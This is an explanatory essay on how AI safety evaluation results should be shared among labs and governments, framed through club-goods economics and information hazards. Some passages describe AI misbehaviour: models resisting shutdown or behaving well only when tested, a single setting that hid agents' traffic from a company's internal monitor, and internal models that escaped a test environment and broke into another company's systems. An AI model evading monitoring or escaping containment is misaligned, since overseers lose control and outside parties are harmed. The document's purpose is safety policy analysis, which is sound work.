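# Safety Evaluation Results as a Club Good Among AI Labs and Governments

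## What a safety evaluation result contains and what kind of good it is

Safety evaluations test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour their developers did not intend. AI companies run them, often before releasing a model, and so do government institutes and independent organisations. The results help a developer decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. They also matter outside the company, including to other developers with similar models, agencies that would have to respond to an attack, and researchers who want to check the company's safety claims.

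If a developer finds that its unreleased model gives real help with a dangerous task, such as the lab work behind a biological weapon, it has to decide whom to tell. A competitor training a similar model could use the warning, and a public health agency could use the time before release to prepare. Outside scientists would want enough detail to judge whether the test was any good. But that detail might also help someone build the weapon, and even a score alone would show competitors how far the developer has got.

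O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a fixed route for reporting dual-use AI capabilities, loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. Whoever found the capability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports on to "defenders", such as government agencies and AI companies, before the public heard, to give them as much time as possible to respond. Companies' own policies can be much looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies that developers publish, describes one company that aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The company has discretion over what it shares, and it does not commit to publishing evaluation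 reports when it deploys a model.

A safety evaluation result contains several different kinds of information. A government agency may urgently need one kind and have no use for another, and only some are harmless to publish.

### Two kinds of evaluation and who runs them

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) divides the tests into two categories. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. The paper lists nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (breaking out of its local environment and operating copies elsewhere). Alignment evaluations test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems.

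Developers need to evaluate both capabilities and alignment. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it misbehaves on its own. To deploy such a model, a developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading AI developers, distinguishes three main methods of safety evaluation in biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically. In a red-team exercise, experts interact with the model as an attacker might and try to get harmful help from it. A controlled study measures how much better people with the model do than people with only existing tools, such as internet search. Whatever the method, evaluators try to bring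 out the model's full ability with careful prompting, extra tools or further training. This is called elicitation, and if it is done poorly, a capable model can look harmless.

Alignment evaluations are harder to do well because the developer wants assurance about behaviour across a very wide range of situations. A model may write that it does not object to being shut down, but still try to avoid it when given a real opportunity. Evaluators therefore test many settings, including "honeypots" that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. They also have to consider that a model may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. The results often consist of a rate of bad behaviour across scenarios and a few striking episodes, whereas a capability test more often reports a score and a threshold.

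Developers run most of these tests themselves, and they know their models best. Two government bodies do similar work: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Independent evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Different organisations may therefore hold different parts of a single result at first. An outside evaluator may have the questions and the answer key, for instance, while the developer has the model and the results of its own internal tests.

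### The layers of a result

A hypothetical biology test shows what the bundle contains. Most of its details come from the sample texts in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The model's scores and the safeguard flaw were invented for this example.

A developer wants to know whether its model gives PhD-level advice on specialised laboratory techniques. The test has 48 questions, each with about six steps of a laboratory procedure that the model must check for errors. Science undergraduates score 60%. Before running the test, the developer records that it will treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, and anything higher as some evidence that the model has it and a reason for more testing. The model scores 58% with plain prompting. It scores 74% when the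 evaluators use a version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests and give it a literature search tool.

| Layer | What it contains in the invented test |
|---|---|
| Headline finding | The developer cannot rule out expert-level help with laboratory troubleshooting |
| Scores | 74%, plus or minus 3 points over ten runs; 58% with plain prompting; 60% for undergraduates |
| Analysis | The model does best on growing viruses; about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers would not need; two reviewers disagree about the risk |
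| Transcripts | The model's complete answers, including its corrected procedures |
| Test items | The 48 questions and the answer key |
| Elicitation method | The prompts, the search tool and the way of getting a model that does not refuse |
| Threat model | A small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most dangerous pathogens on a US government list |
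| Specific vulnerability | A form of words that gets past the safeguards planned for the released model |

The headline depends on the layers beneath it. Had the developer stopped at plain prompting, it would have reported 58% and announced that the model lacked the capability. A reader who saw only that announcement could not have spotted the problem. McCaslin and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of real reports, whose readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model or of the elicitation. Some reports give only the results with safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it will be if users find a way around them.

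The layers that make a headline result credible are also the ones that could do the most harm if misused. Shevlane and colleagues point out that others could train a model on the questions to make it better at the dangerous task. They could also try the elicitation method on similar models, and a full transcript may contain working instructions.

Each layer can also be disclosed in part. The sample test question in McCaslin and colleagues' standard asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. The pathogen's name, the trait and the genetic changes in the sample answer are blacked out, but a reader can still see the kind of task, the length of answer it needs, and that the question is at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty. These details are informative but of little use to an attacker.

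Alignment results have the same layers with different contents. The items are scenarios, the threat model might be an AI agent that sabotages its developer's research, and the vulnerability may lie in the company's defences instead of the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system with which the company monitors its internal AI agents. METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from one product, Claude Code, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitoring. Anthropic could accept the public knowing that METR found gaps, but publishing the name of the setting before a fix would reveal how to evade the monitoring.

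### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties, excludability and rivalry, which help explain why the layers call for different treatment. Excludability is how well a holder can keep others from using a good. Rivalry is how much one party's use of a good reduces its value to others. Dividing each property into high and low gives four kinds of goods. The table places the layers of the invented test among them, with everyday examples for comparison.

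| | Exclusion is easy | Exclusion is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **High rivalry** | *Private goods:* food, clothing. Test items that one evaluator keeps | *Common-pool resources:* fisheries, groundwater. Published test items |
| **Low rivalry** | *Club goods:* cinemas, private parks. Withheld scores, analysis, transcripts, elicitation methods, threat models and vulnerabilities | *Public goods:* national defence, weather forecasts. The published headline, and any other published layer except the test items |

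Most layers are in the bottom row because they are information, and any number of people can read a score without using it up. A contributor to the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information in the Public Domain* (2003) says the same of knowledge in general, but adds that access can still take effort, since somebody has to teach a newcomer to read the periodic table. Similarly, the transcripts of a virology test are of little use to an agency with no virologist. Once the agency has one, it can read them without leaving less for other readers.

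A published headline score is then a public good, because everyone can use it, including competitors and governments that contributed nothing to the test. A withheld score has the same content and is a club good only because someone chooses to exclude others from it. Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, argue that a good's type is not inherent but depends on technology and institutions and can change with them. Evaluation results change type much more easily in one direction, because a developer can publish a secret score but cannot make a published one secret again. This is some reason to start with a small circle when in doubt.

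Exclusion is also less complete than the table suggests. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* describes technology as a nonrival, only partially excludable good, and evaluation results fit that description well. One reason is that using information tends to reveal that it exists, as the National Academies volume also notes. If a developer suddenly delays a release and adds strict filters for virology questions, competitors can guess roughly what its tests found.

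Test items differ from the other layers because a question measures ability only if the model has not been trained on it. Once the 48 questions are on the internet, they may end up in the training data of many models, by accident or because a developer wants a better score. A high or low score then means little, a problem known as contamination. Published items are therefore like a fishery, which anyone can enter and which heavy use ruins for everyone. A test that a few institutes share under strict rules falls between a private good and a club good, because all the members can use it but each additional holder makes a leak more likely.

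A second source of rivalry is commercial value. A developer loses nothing in safety when a competitor reads its scores, but it may lose quite a lot commercially, because dangerous capabilities tend to rise with a model's general ability and the competitor therefore learns something about an unreleased product. Shevlane and colleagues worried that this could make everyone less safe if companies that learned they were behind cut corners to catch up. They suggested that developers promptly tell one another about unexpected alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model crosses certain high thresholds, and withhold the details until deployment. Alignment problems reveal less about how good the product is.

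The economic categories do not account for harm. Keeping people out of an ordinary club good is wasteful, since one more viewer in a half-empty cinema costs nothing, so low rivalry is normally a reason to let more people in. That reasoning works for the headline of the invented test but not for the wording that defeats the safeguards, because the next reader may be an attacker, and the exclusion is meant to keep attackers out. How often disclosure helps attackers is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from layer to layer.

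### Public, shared and private results

A holder can make each layer public, share it within a group, or keep it private. The group might be two government institutes, a set of competing companies, or a wider network of agencies and vetted researchers. If the layer is private, only the party that ran the test and the model's developer know about it.

The word "private" has two meanings here. A private *good* is both excludable and rival, while a private *result* is one that its holders have not shared. The vulnerability in the invented test is a private result for as long as the developer keeps it to itself, but it is not a private good, because ten companies could use the information at once to check their own safeguards.

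The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, similarly sorts the parts of a biology evaluation into public disclosure, disclosure among trusted networks and private disclosure. Its private tier is somewhat wider than the definition above, since it can include government agencies that need the information for a decision. Usefully, the brief assigns a tier to each part rather than to the whole evaluation, so the developer in the example could publish its headline, give the full threat model to a trusted network and keep the vulnerability to itself.

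How widely a result is shared can also change over time. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The early-warning scheme of O'Brien and colleagues likewise informs a small group first and the public later. Information that is not made public can still support a public claim. Under the standard of McCaslin and colleagues, a developer may omit sensitive details from its report if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms in the report what it has seen.

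### Access to results and access to models

Readers of an evaluation report learn what someone else's test found, while evaluators with access to the model can run new tests. Public discussion tends to conflate these two kinds of access as "transparency" or "external access".

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it, and adds time as a third element. With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data, and white-box access covers all of the internals. Information about the model has its own scale, and includes the developer's own evaluation results. At the minimal level, the developer only makes general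 assertions about its internal tests. At the next, it explains its methods and gives sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the most comprehensive, it hands over full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

An outside party can have extensive access to a model but little access to the developer's test results, or the reverse. In one evaluation, METR worked directly with an OpenAI model but received only the company's assurance that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The reverse is more common, since everyone who reads a system card (the document in which a developer reports its safety tests at release) has results without any special access to the model. Readers who notice that the developer of the invented test reported only the 58% still cannot run the better-elicited version to find the 74%.

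The two kinds of access also differ as goods. Sending a report to a fifth agency takes almost no effort, but giving a fifth evaluator access to an unreleased model takes staff time, security precautions and some of the limited time before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Model access is thus much closer to a private good than evaluation results are, and a developer that shares reports freely may still have good reasons to ration access.

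Deep access does not guarantee that anyone else will learn what the evaluator found. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In their paper on these assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe four degrees of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend publishing a detailed report at least quarterly. But an evaluator could spend months with a company's most sensitive systems under an agreement that forbids any public disclosure.

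Even investigators working inside a company may not be able to query the model they are studying. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could examine how the agents had behaved, but they could not query the model involved, so they could not test whether it would do the same thing again.

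## How large a sharing club should be

A developer that decides not to publish part of a result can still share it with others, but must choose how many. The standard theory of such choices comes from the economist James Buchanan, whose *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) asks how many people should share the cost and use of something like a swimming pool. Earlier theory had dealt mainly with private goods, which are best used by one person or household, and pure public goods, which are best shared by everyone. For most goods, the best number lies somewhere in between. Each new member of a swimming club lowers the others' fees, but beyond some point the pool gets crowded.

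### The two conditions

Hindriks and Myles give a compact version of the theory in *Intermediate Public Economics* (2004). All members are alike, and each has income M. The club provides an amount G of the shared good at a total cost C(G), which its n members split equally. Each member therefore has x = M − C(G)/n left for everything else. A member's wellbeing, U(x, G, n), rises with x and G and falls with n once crowding sets in. The club chooses G and n to maximize this wellbeing.

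Suppose that membership is fixed and the club is considering slightly more of the good. Each member gains U_G, the extra wellbeing from one more unit. Each also pays C′(G)/n more, where C′(G) is the marginal cost, and loses U_x in wellbeing for every dollar paid. At the best level of G the gain and the loss are equal, which gives the first condition:

n × (U_G / U_x) = C′(G)

The ratio U_G/U_x is the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of money a member would give up for one more unit of the good. The club should keep expanding the good until the total its members would pay for another unit equals the cost of that unit. If ten AI companies would each pay $8,000 for a new batch of test questions, the batch is worth writing if it costs up to $80,000, although no company would pay that much alone.

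Now suppose that G is fixed and the club is considering another member. Everyone's share of the bill falls by about C/n², and everyone puts up with a little more crowding. The second condition balances the two:

C(G) / n² = −U_n / U_x

The right-hand side is the monetary value of the crowding loss that each existing member suffers when one more joins. The left-hand side, the saving, shrinks quickly as the club grows. If a test costs $600,000, a sixth member cuts each share from $120,000 to $100,000, but a twenty-first cuts it only from $30,000 to about $28,600. Even mild crowding will therefore eventually stop such a club from growing.

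Without crowding, the right-hand side is zero and another member is always worth adding. Buchanan concluded that for a pure public good every finite club is too small, even one that includes everybody. Most layers of an evaluation result are also nonrival, so only some other form of crowding could justify limiting the club.

### What crowding means for information

One drawback of a larger club is a higher risk of leaks. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what the British and American institutes should share with their counterparts abroad and warned that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each member has the same chance q of leaking a result over some period, independently of the others. All n members keep the secret with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 2%, that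 chance is 11% for 6 members and 45% for 30.

Good estimates of q are hard to find. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret. He estimated leak rates from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. The rate was about 4 leaks per million people per year in the first two cases and about 245 per million in the FBI case.

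These rates are per person, but the members of an evaluation club are organisations, and many people in each may read a result. At the FBI rate, an organisation with about 80 readers has a 2% chance of a leak within a year. At the lowest rate, an organisation with about 5,000 readers has the same chance. Both figures are rough. Grimes counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer can have known about PRISM, and this lowers his estimate of the leak rate. He also studied only secrets that came out, which may raise it, and he left out theft by outsiders, a serious risk for anything attackers want.

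Still, group size and duration matter a great deal in his model. To keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years, a group can have about 2,500 people at the lowest leak rate and about 40 at the highest. At the lowest rate, the limit halves if the secret must last ten years. Grimes thought secrets last mainly because few people know them, and less because those people are unusually discreet. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) extended the model to groups that grow. A secret held by a constant 53,000 or so public health staff would have an even chance of exposure after 171 weeks, but after only 50 weeks if a fast-growing number of researchers also knew it. An evaluation club with a fixed membership can grow in the same way if its members keep adding staff to the project.

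Members can also leak on purpose and with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Each person's judgement contains some random error, so the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone badly overestimates the value of going public. In the paper's numerical example, disclosure would be harmful, and one person acting alone has about a 16% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people talk the decision through first, or defer to a rule that the group accepts. A sharing club could adopt a rule that no member publishes on its own judgement.

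Competitive loss, the commercial rivalry described earlier, is a second form of crowding, and it can occur without a leak. A rival inside the club that learns how a developer got a model to perform a difficult task may be able to improve its own model. Thurnherr adds that results can point competitors towards research directions they would not have thought promising. The loss depends on who joins as well as how many. Admitting a public health agency does the developer almost no commercial harm, while admitting its closest competitor may do a lot. The loss also shrinks after the model's release, because competitors can then test it themselves. Thurnherr therefore treats pre-deployment test results as much more sensitive before release than after it.

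Trust is also slower to build in a large group. Six members have 15 pairwise relationships among them, and thirty have 435. Not every pair needs to be close, but each member has to believe that all the others will handle its information carefully. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from a government institute that passes it on too widely, unless the law compels them to provide it. This reverses the usual effect of size. A swimming club with more members can normally justify a larger pool, but an evaluation club with more members may find that it has less to share. (Members may also contribute little simply because they can benefit anyway, which is a separate problem.)

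### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has already run and paid for a test, so there is no bill to split, and the benefit of adding a recipient is whatever that recipient can do with the result. There are 1,000 possible recipients, in order of how much they would gain. The k-th gains 60/k units, which means 60 for the first, 30 for the second and 6 for the tenth. Each has a 2% chance of leaking. A leak costs an amount L, however many recipients leak. The developer's own chance of leaking is left out, since it exists whether or not it shares. The net gain from sharing with n recipients is then

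60 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) − L × (1 − 0.98^n)

| Recipients | Total benefit | Chance of a leak | Net gain if a leak costs 1,000 | Net gain if a leak costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2% | 40 | 58 |
| 2 | 90 | 4% | 50 | 86 |
| 3 | 110 | 6% | 51 | 104 |
| 6 | 147 | 11% | 33 | 136 |
| 30 | 240 | 45% | −215 | 194 |
| 1,000 | 449 | Almost 100% | −551 | 349 |

If a leak causes a loss of 1,000, the best club has three members and a net gain of about 51. The third member brings a benefit of 20 and adds 19.2 to the expected loss from a leak. A fourth would bring a benefit of 15 but add 18.8 to the expected loss. If a leak causes a loss of only 100, the developer gains most by sharing with everyone. A leak is then practically certain, so this amounts to publishing the result.

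Between these two cases, the best club grows from three members to ten as the loss from a leak falls from 1,000 to about 335, and then jumps to all 1,000 members. A club of 50 or 500 is never the best choice, whatever the loss from a leak, because once one recipient has leaked the secret, further leaks do no more harm. The n-th recipient adds q × L × (1 − q)^(n−1) to the expected loss, and this amount falls as n grows. When L is 1,000, the first recipient adds 20 and the hundredth adds less than 3, since someone else has probably leaked already.

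If all recipients benefit equally, even the small club is no longer worthwhile. Suppose that each recipient gains 5 and a leak causes a loss of 1,000. The first recipient is not worth including, because it adds 20 to the expected loss. From the seventieth onwards, each recipient gains more than it adds to the expected loss. The developer should therefore keep the result to itself if there are 196 or fewer possible recipients, and publish it if there are more. A limited club makes sense only if a few recipients can do much more with the result than the rest, or are much less likely to leak it.

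The harm from a leak differs greatly between the layers of a result, so the model supports choosing a separate circle of recipients for each layer, as the Frontier Model Forum does. Under the model, the right circle can also change abruptly. Once a developer has fixed a flaw in its safeguards, the best audience for that flaw may go from a handful of organisations straight to the public.

Thurnherr reaches a similar division by judgement rather than calculation. The two institutes would share evaluation standards and testing software with the whole network by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and results for released models. They would not share results for unreleased models with the network, but might share them with one trusted ally.

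### Where the model is too simple

The leak formula treats each member as an independent risk. But if all the members read a result on the same server, one break-in exposes it regardless of the club's size. In the extreme case where the server is the only weak point and has a 2% chance of a breach, the chance of a leak is 2% for 6 members or 30, so there is no security reason to keep the club small. A large club can make its members less careful, however, because it is harder to work out who leaked. If q had risen from 2% to 4% by the time a club reached 30 members, the formula would give a 71% chance of a leak instead of 45%.

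Members also differ in how well they protect information, so the order of admission should depend on security as well as benefit. In the version of the example where a leak costs 1,000, suppose two recipients are already in. The third candidate would gain 20, but if its chance of leaking is 3% instead of 2%, it adds about 29 to the expected cost and should stay out. The fourth would gain only 15, but its chance of leaking is 1%, so it adds less than 10 and should come in. A small agency with good security can be a better member than a large company with poor security, even if the company would make more use of the result.

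The harm from a leak also depends on who obtains the result, which a single figure cannot capture. A leak to one competitor may do only commercial damage, while a leak to one capable attacker could do more harm than a front-page story. The benefits are uncertain too, and a recipient may not know how useful a result is until it has read it. Numbers as precise as those in the table would therefore be misleading in a real decision. The abrupt jump between a small club and publication is a more reliable finding, because it follows from each additional holder adding less risk than the last.

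### What the members leave out

The club size that is best for members can be too large or too small for society. Suppose a leak would do 1,000 units of harm, 900 of them to people outside the club, such as the victims of an attack. The members count only their own 100, so they share with all 1,000 recipients, although a club of three would be best for society.

The opposite error, making the club too small, may be at least as common in evaluation sharing. Suppose the members would again lose 1,000 from a leak, but 700 of that is business lost to competitors. The members settle on three recipients. For society, much of the 700 is a transfer, because the business one company loses goes to another. If all of it is a transfer, society loses only 300 from a leak, and sharing with everyone is best, with a net gain to society of 149 compared with 92 for the club of three. This comparison slightly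 overstates the benefit of openness, because a developer that expects to lose business whenever it shares a result may run fewer tests.

Members also overlook some of the benefits, because a developer that uses a shared result to improve its safeguards protects many people who will never see the result. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage AI training data, describes the safety of AI systems as a public good. It argues that developers have an incentive to rely on one another's safety work and cut corners on their own. If the benefits to outsiders doubled every figure in the example, the best club at a leak cost of 1,000 would have six members instead of three.

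Some clubs even profit when outsiders are exposed. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models a firm that buys information about software flaws and shares it only with paying subscribers. The paper compares this firm with CERT, a public-interest body that relied on voluntary reports, contacted the software's maker and then warned everyone. The firm charges a fee that only users with a lot to lose will pay, so part of the market stays unprotected. Once its subscribers are safe, the firm can also leak flaws, which leads to more attacks on everyone else and so makes a subscription more valuable. If leaking is allowed, the firm is almost always worse for society than CERT. Banning leaks helps, but the firm is then better than CERT only under certain conditions. A publicly funded body that pays for discoveries is always better than the firm.

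This theoretical result is about a monopolist that sells subscriptions. AI developers that exchange test results don't sell subscriptions, and they would have no obvious reason to leak a flaw deliberately. But the milder incentive still applies, because a developer may gain customers when a competitor outside the club has a safety failure that a shared warning could have prevented.

Economists have also disputed whether Buchanan's clubs are efficient for society as a whole. *Public Goods & Club Goods* (McNutt, 1998) recounts Yew-Kwang Ng's objection that Buchanan had maximised the average net benefit per member instead of the total. The two measures can favour very different club sizes. In the worked example, the average is highest with a single recipient, whether a leak costs 1,000 or 100, because each later recipient gains less than the one before. Buchanan's defenders replied that Ng had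 maximised the total for one club, which is not generally best for society either. The two sides disagreed partly because they were solving different problems. If people left out of one club can form another just like it, and the population divides evenly into such clubs, clubs that are best for their own members can also be best overall.

That defence is weak for AI evaluations, because there are few advanced developers and tests are expensive to repeat. Hindriks and Myles show that it fails when the best club size is large relative to the population. If six is the best size and there are nine developers, three are left over. They can form a smaller club, with fewer results to exchange and a larger share of each bill, or go without one. A second club would also have to rediscover dangerous findings that the first already has. Some repetition can be useful, however. Thurnherr points out that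 several institutes should scrutinise important findings, and that too much sharing could lead them all to depend on the same methods.

Buchanan did not want an outside planner to decide what was best for society. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, explains that Buchanan developed the theory of clubs as part of an alternative in which people pay what a shared good is worth to them and an arrangement is justified if everyone agrees to it. Even by this standard, agreement among the members of an evaluation club is not enough when a leak could harm people who have no say in the club. Giving outsiders representation, for instance through a government agency with a seat in the club, would partly meet this objection, as long as the agency weighs the benefits of openness as well as the risk of leaks.

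The rules for releasing information matter as much as the number of members. A club can guard against a reckless member by requiring everyone's consent before anything becomes public, but Bostrom and colleagues note that one overcautious member can then block a release that would do good. If each member has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a club of six will block a beneficial release 47% of the time, and a club of thirty 96% of the time. A majority vote would make such mistakes less likely, as would a fixed date on which a result becomes public unless the members vote to keep it secret for longer.

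## When publishing a result helps an attacker

The harm from a leak, which the previous section's worked example reduced to a single number, depends on what a hostile reader could do with the leaked part of the result. The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues such hazards but does not try to measure how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

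### Data, ideas and attention

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the hypothetical biology test from the first section, the transcripts are the clearest example, because they contain laboratory procedures that the model has corrected. If the developer publishes them to show that it graded the answers fairly, a reader who is stuck on one of those procedures can copy the correction without using the model or getting past any safeguards.

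An idea hazard can arise without such detail. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can help others replicate it. In the invented test, removing the model's refusals and adding a search tool raised its score from 58% to 74%. If the developer publishes both scores and mentions the tool but keeps every prompt secret, readers still learn that this kind of modification is worth the effort. Someone could then download an open-weight model and modify it in a similar way.

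An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Attackers have many ways of doing harm to choose from, so pointing out the most promising ones saves them work. A report showing that a model does best in one area of virology, or that one company's safeguards are weaker than the rest, would narrow their search even if it contained no instructions.

In at least one documented case, public warnings led a group to seek the weapons they described. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point quotes a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, sent to a colleague in April 1999. He wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant warnings. The two men started a weapons programme the following month. Its budget was only $2,000 to $4,000, so the warnings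 prompted the group to pursue these weapons but did little to help it build them.

Removing sensitive details works best against data hazards. A developer can black out a pathogen's name in a sample question, but readers will still see that the model can answer questions of that kind. Attention hazards are the hardest to remove, since a headline alone can create one.

How much a published result helps an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. A published piece matters less if many other pieces are missing, and the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous to publish. The paper also singles out information that can substitute for another resource. A transcript of expert-level troubleshooting, for example, may substitute for an adviser whom a small group would struggle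 to recruit.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's scheme for biology evaluations starts from the precautionary rule that developers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create information or attention hazards. For eight of the scheme's 18 categories of information, the right audience may depend on the result.

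| Usual audience | Parts with a fixed audience | Parts whose audience depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; field of biology; outline of the methods; methods for public benchmarks; results on public benchmarks; profile of participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | Detailed evaluation methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis; elicitation methods |
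| Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

The public would learn how accurate the model was, how people performed on the same test, and how the developer rated the risk with and without safeguards. They would also see one example question, with any hazardous words removed. Trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key suppliers, would receive the full threat model, although it should stay mostly private for the most severe threats. The 48 questions of the invented test would stay private.

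A developer would normally name the models it tested, but not if the results reveal a weakness in one of them that could significantly increase biological risk. An analysis that points to an exploitable flaw should be published only after the developer has fixed the flaw. Even a main finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. The fixed categories also allow some discretion, since footnotes let evaluators be vague about the sub-field and the participants when the results are sensitive.

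The Frontier Model Forum also reports an argument, which it attributes to "some experts", that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. One reason is that the details are less hazardous if the model cannot do the dangerous task. The other is that outsiders need those details to check the claim. The first reason holds only if the test is accurate, because if the claim is wrong, the developer has published details about a dangerous model. The second is more convincing. For example, outsiders should scrutinize the claim of a developer that reports 58% and declares its model safe. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, however, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

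The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most openly about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their methods, but there was not enough agreement to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers could publish general principles, such as the use of tools, and the number of hours they spent. McCaslin and colleagues ask for much more. To meet their standard in full, a developer must describe how it designed its prompts, what data it used for any further training, and how much computing it allowed for each answer, though it can leave out sensitive details.

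The main argument for keeping elicitation methods secret is that they could also improve a rival's models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions.

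### What outsiders can infer from silence

Under the Forum's scheme, developers make some publication decisions after seeing the result. This is sensible for any single result, but outsiders who know the practice can learn from what is missing. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that developers withhold 90% of dangerous results and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, so developers withhold 180 dangerous results and 40 safe ones. Since 82% of the withheld results are dangerous, an outsider who finds that a model's result is unpublished should raise their estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to 82%.

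The same calculation works with odds:

odds of danger after silence = odds before × (share of dangerous results withheld ÷ share of safe results withheld)

The odds that a result is dangerous start at 1 to 4. Developers are 18 times as likely to withhold a dangerous result as a safe one, so if a result is withheld, the odds that it is dangerous rise to 18 to 4, a probability of about 82%.

Developers could make silence less informative by withholding more safe results. If they withheld half of them, an outsider who saw no published result should put the chance of danger at only 31%, but the public would lose half of the reassuring results. A developer with a safe result usually wants to publish it, however, partly because customers and regulators may otherwise suspect that the result was dangerous. If developers withheld only 1% of safe results, the outsider should put the chance of danger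 at 96%. More openness about inability claims would add to the problem, because a thin report would then suggest that the developer could not make such a claim.

If a developer publishes nothing, readers may suspect a problem but can't tell what it is. A gap in an otherwise full report can reveal more. If a developer normally names the sub-field of biology but omits it this time, readers can compare the report with earlier ones and guess where the problem lies. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. Lewis and colleagues observe that trying to suppress information late can be even worse, because a public dispute over whether to release it also draws attention to it.

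The remedy is to decide what to publish before knowing the result. If a developer reports whatever it has found on a fixed schedule, such as with every release or every six months, outsiders can't infer bad news from the timing of a report unless the developer breaks the schedule. A standard format likewise prevents them from inferring bad news from what a report leaves out. If developers always send their prompts and full threat models to a trusted network and never publish them, they withhold 100% of these details for both dangerous and safe models, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and an outsider's estimate stays at 20%.

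The reporting standard of McCaslin and colleagues could provide much of such a format. Under it, developers state which scores would count as evidence of danger and whether they set those thresholds before running the test. They must also say so if they did not try alternative test conditions. Developers can show sensitive details to an independent party instead of publishing them. If they do this only for alarming results, the independent party's statement will itself suggest that the result was alarming, so they should do it for routine results too.

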